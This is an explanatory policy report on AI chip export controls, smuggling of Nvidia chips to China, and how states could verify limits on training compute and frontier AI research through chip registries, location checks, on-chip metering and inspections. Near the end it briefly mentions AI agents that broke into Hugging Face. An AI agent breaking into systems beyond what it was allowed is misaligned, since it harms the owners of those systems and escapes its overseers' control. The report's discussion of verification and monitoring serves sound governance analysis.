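Chinese companies could also use American chips remotely. The 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting, so data centres in Southeast Asia bought the chips and rented them to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured chip sales to China, but BIS (2026) said that the Treasury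 and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The bureau now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says this will probably surprise many companies in the region.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP of computing power. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For an Nvidia H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 chips. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about ten months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, and four to six months to train a model like the efficient Chinese ones that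 fall below it. The limit is therefore low enough to affect serious developers.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for running a finished one. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American and the exporter files monthly reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

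### Smuggling and China's computing gap

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. In March prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology. But on 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

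Smuggling can be hard to tell from legal trade. Authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted chips to China. Until November such a company could buy the chips without a licence, so a large order was not suspicious in itself. The United States has now put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

The research firm SemiAnalysis says, based on its data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). At about one kilowatt per chip, that is enough power for 1.5 million H100s. If servers cost roughly $40,000 per chip, the Super Micro case involved about 60,000 chips, or 4 percent of that 1.5 million.

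A second estimate is hard to reconcile with the first. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China to have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, with about 23 percent of it abroad. That leaves the equivalent of about 1.3 million at home. SemiAnalysis's figure implies more than that from smuggled chips alone, and China also has chips that it made itself or imported legally. Either one of the estimates is badly wrong, or many of the smuggled chips are older models that do less work per watt.

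The gap with the rest of the world is large on either estimate. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If those were all about as powerful as an H100, China's 1.7 million would be around 8 percent. By the institute's figures, China was due to add the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of it rented abroad. One of the institute's experts thinks the new rule could halve the rented part, which would leave China with about 2.7 million at the end of 2027 instead of 3 million. The 879,000 approved chips would have been worth far more to China than that difference, so the licensing decisions of early 2026 look more important than the loophole.

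Shortages do seem to slow Chinese laboratories. Several are stretching the time between releases from six months to a year or more, according to an ABC News report cited in *Chip-Exportkontrollen*. But controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Trump made this point in November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026): "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Huawei has said that its next AI chip will be ready three quarters ahead of schedule. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while lax ones allow steady evasion.

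### What states would have to check

Export controls restrain only the buyer. If states agreed to limit training, each would also have to verify that the others were complying at home. *How to Catch a GPU* divides this verification into three tasks.

The regime would have to ensure that every new chip goes to a monitored site. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging to installation. States would refuse to transfer chips or chipmaking machines outside the regime, and would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. According to the paper, this should work for now, because few plants exist and a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

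Inspectors must also ensure that monitored chips do only permitted work, which the paper calls preventing escape. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power to the building. A shutdown is crude but reliable, and the other methods exist mainly to let legitimate work continue.

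Detecting chips outside the regime is the task most likely to fail. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company, but it identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of them. That effort looked only at large sites, so a determined search would find more. Still, something like a million chips might remain unaccounted for, and smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings:

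| Size in H100s | Power | What an outsider can see | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is hard to conceal | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 8 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | More than 6 years |

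The times assume that the chips run at half their peak speed. Satellites seem to reliably find sites of 10 megawatts or more, but the evidence is a single public study, whose software found every site of that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the data centres in the study had not been concealed. The paper could not rule out that a state trying to conceal a site could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

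An agreement becomes harder to enforce every year as the compute needed for a given ability falls. If that amount halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A secret site could then do with 1,000 chips what used to take 10,000, and inspectors could no longer detect it by its cooling. An agreement meant to prevent a particular ability would have to keep lowering its limit, which would bring more owners under inspection. Inspectors could still track and monitor known chips, at a higher cost, but finding unknown ones might become impossible.

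Developers may also learn to train models without large sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far from the frontier, but a developer could already split a training run between cloud companies so that none of them sees enough to report.

### Which tools exist

Ansari sorted 20 hardware tools by how close they are to use. These are the ones that matter most for an agreement:

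| Tool | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power monitoring | Meters or infrared images reveal large, steady loads | Usable now for finding big sites | Cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation |
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and factories | Usable now | Needs many people and is not continuous |
| Chip registry | Each chip has an identity and a record of its owners | Near-term | Misses chips whose owners don't report them |
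| Location check | A chip answers signals from servers at known places | Near-term as software | Someone might build equipment to fake the replies |
| Attestation | A chip signs a statement about the software it runs | Near-term for cooperative users; needs research for a treaty | Nvidia's H100 version covers single chips, not large clusters |
| On-chip metering | A circuit counts operations and can stop the chip at a limit | Needs research | The owner can physically attack the chip |
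| Joint approval | A large training run starts only if several governments sign | Speculative | No prototype exists |

Location checks are the closest to practical use. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, a tiny fraction of the chips' value. Nvidia has built such software and offers it as an option, but it has opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory. Congress may add the bill to the annual defence act it expects to pass in December.

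On-chip metering would be much more useful to a treaty because it could measure what a training limit restricts. In one design, 10,000 small circuits spread across a chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and disable part of the chip when it runs out. Together they would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Nobody has made such a chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough chips carry the feature. Work that began in 2026 would therefore finish between about late 2031 and 2034. That leaves little time to spare, because Ansari roughly estimates that the concentration of chipmaking that lets governments demand such features could erode by 2032 or 2036.

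A state that owns a chip and has a good laboratory can defeat any meter on it. Ansari thinks this matters less than it seems, because attacking thousands of chips one by one is impractical, and tampering only has to leave evidence that an inspector can find. A hidden flaw inserted by a state during manufacture is a bigger worry, because it would affect every chip in the batch. Few countries will also want to buy computers that the US government can switch off. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip would help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

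### Why research is harder to check than chips

A limit on chips becomes less effective if research continues, because better methods let developers do more with the chips they have. Some proposals would therefore also restrict research into more capable AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states could verify compliance with such restrictions. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports a halt to the development of superintelligence.

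Research into better AI methods is hard to detect because much of it needs little computing capacity. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and no known method could find every cluster of that size. Inspectors are helped by researchers' eventual need for bigger clusters, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. It also helps that perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would reduce effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

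Scher lists 28 possible checks, most of them less technical than the hardware tools. Whistleblowers look especially useful, and states could pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They could also have AI read the code for training runs on monitored clusters and flag any unfamiliar method. A secret team might still discover a new method using a few chips of its own, but it couldn't use that method on the large clusters without an inspector seeing it.

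Automating AI research weakens many of these checks. An AI system that does research can't report violations for a reward or be interviewed, and anyone with its weights can copy it. Once models do most of the research, a secret project needs only chips, and not many of them. A research ban would therefore be easier to verify if states agreed to it before that point, which seems close based on the companies' own figures. The checks also carry a risk, because a government could suppress research or dissent it dislikes by using software that monitors scientists' computers.

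### How far the nuclear comparison goes

People who propose an international agreement usually compare it to the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Much of the comparison holds, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, have peaceful and dangerous uses, are expensive to produce and come from a few plants. The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them. A chip registry with data centre inspections would work in much the same way.

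Most of the differences between AI and nuclear technology make AI harder to control. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors at a border can find it, while a crate of chips looks like any other electronics. A stolen model can be copied and spread, unlike stolen uranium. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

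An AI agreement would also differ politically from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty's compulsory inspections apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers are largely exempt, whereas an AI agreement would have to start with inspections of the two leading powers. The arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, but they involved counting missiles and bombers, which have no civilian customers. AI data centres serve ordinary businesses, and the centres' owners would object to foreign inspectors near their trade secrets.

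Even a good inspection right in a treaty may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever demanded one.

### Diplomacy since Bletchley

The summits that followed the Bletchley Declaration gradually moved away from safety. At Seoul in May 2024, besides the company commitments, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes. A larger group, without China, promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds and concentrated on investment and access. About 60 countries, including China, signed a general statement there, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance used his speech to warn against excessive regulation. At Delhi in February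 2026, dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a nonbinding declaration that mostly concerned the benefits of AI for development.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. The first two meetings were set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel can report but not recommend particular policies, which makes it much more like the UN's climate panel than the IAEA. Military AI is outside its remit.

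Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that in November 2026, three European non-profits, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 to watch for dangers in the banking system. It coordinates national regulators but can't bind them. If Canada's board follows the same model, it could share warnings about incidents such as the Medicare breach but could not order a developer to stop.

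The EU renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time, and Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The midterms help less than European officials might hope, because only the president can negotiate a treaty for the United States, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it.

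### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China matter more than any summit declaration because most leading developers are in those two countries. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

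Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to define a major operation. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

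As of December 2026, the United States wants to keep its lead, sell China only older chips and talk about accidents and weapons. China is asking for cooperation and an end to the chip curbs. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". In the same week, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres.

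The export controls make such an offer more likely by giving the United States something to trade, since China might accept inspections in return for chips. But each new restriction also makes an offer less likely, because it pushes China to build a supply chain that no foreign registry covers and makes American talk of shared safety sound like another way to hold China back.

### Does restraint only help rivals?

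Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Many in the industry make a similar argument about regulation in general, saying that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it and nobody will be safer. This argument has some force, because Chinese open models have been measured at only about four to seven months behind in hacking. A one-year American pause could well leave a Chinese company in front, and that company would be outside American law and perhaps less careful.

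One reply is that following is easier than leading. If Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models, they would probably slow down too once those models stopped improving. They would also have to overtake American developers with far fewer chips. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect would be, and it would be risky to test.

A better reply is that few of the rules under discussion would delay a developer by anything close to a year. The 21-day wait in Warner's draft bill is between a tenth and a sixth of the lead, and the developer could keep training its next model during the wait. Isolating test environments or reporting break-ins would cause even less delay. The argument about rivals is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but people often use it against rules that would barely slow anyone down.

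It also assumes that the main danger is someone else's model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and a faster race would have given OpenAI less time to notice them. A company that saves time by neglecting the security of its model weights may also lose its lead if the rival it is trying to beat steals them.

None of this answers the objection that a long pause would require China to stop too, and a way to verify that it had. On-chip meters won't be available to verify this until the 2030s. For an earlier pause, governments would have to rely on inspectors, power meters and switched-off buildings, and accept that they might miss a secret site with a few thousand chips.
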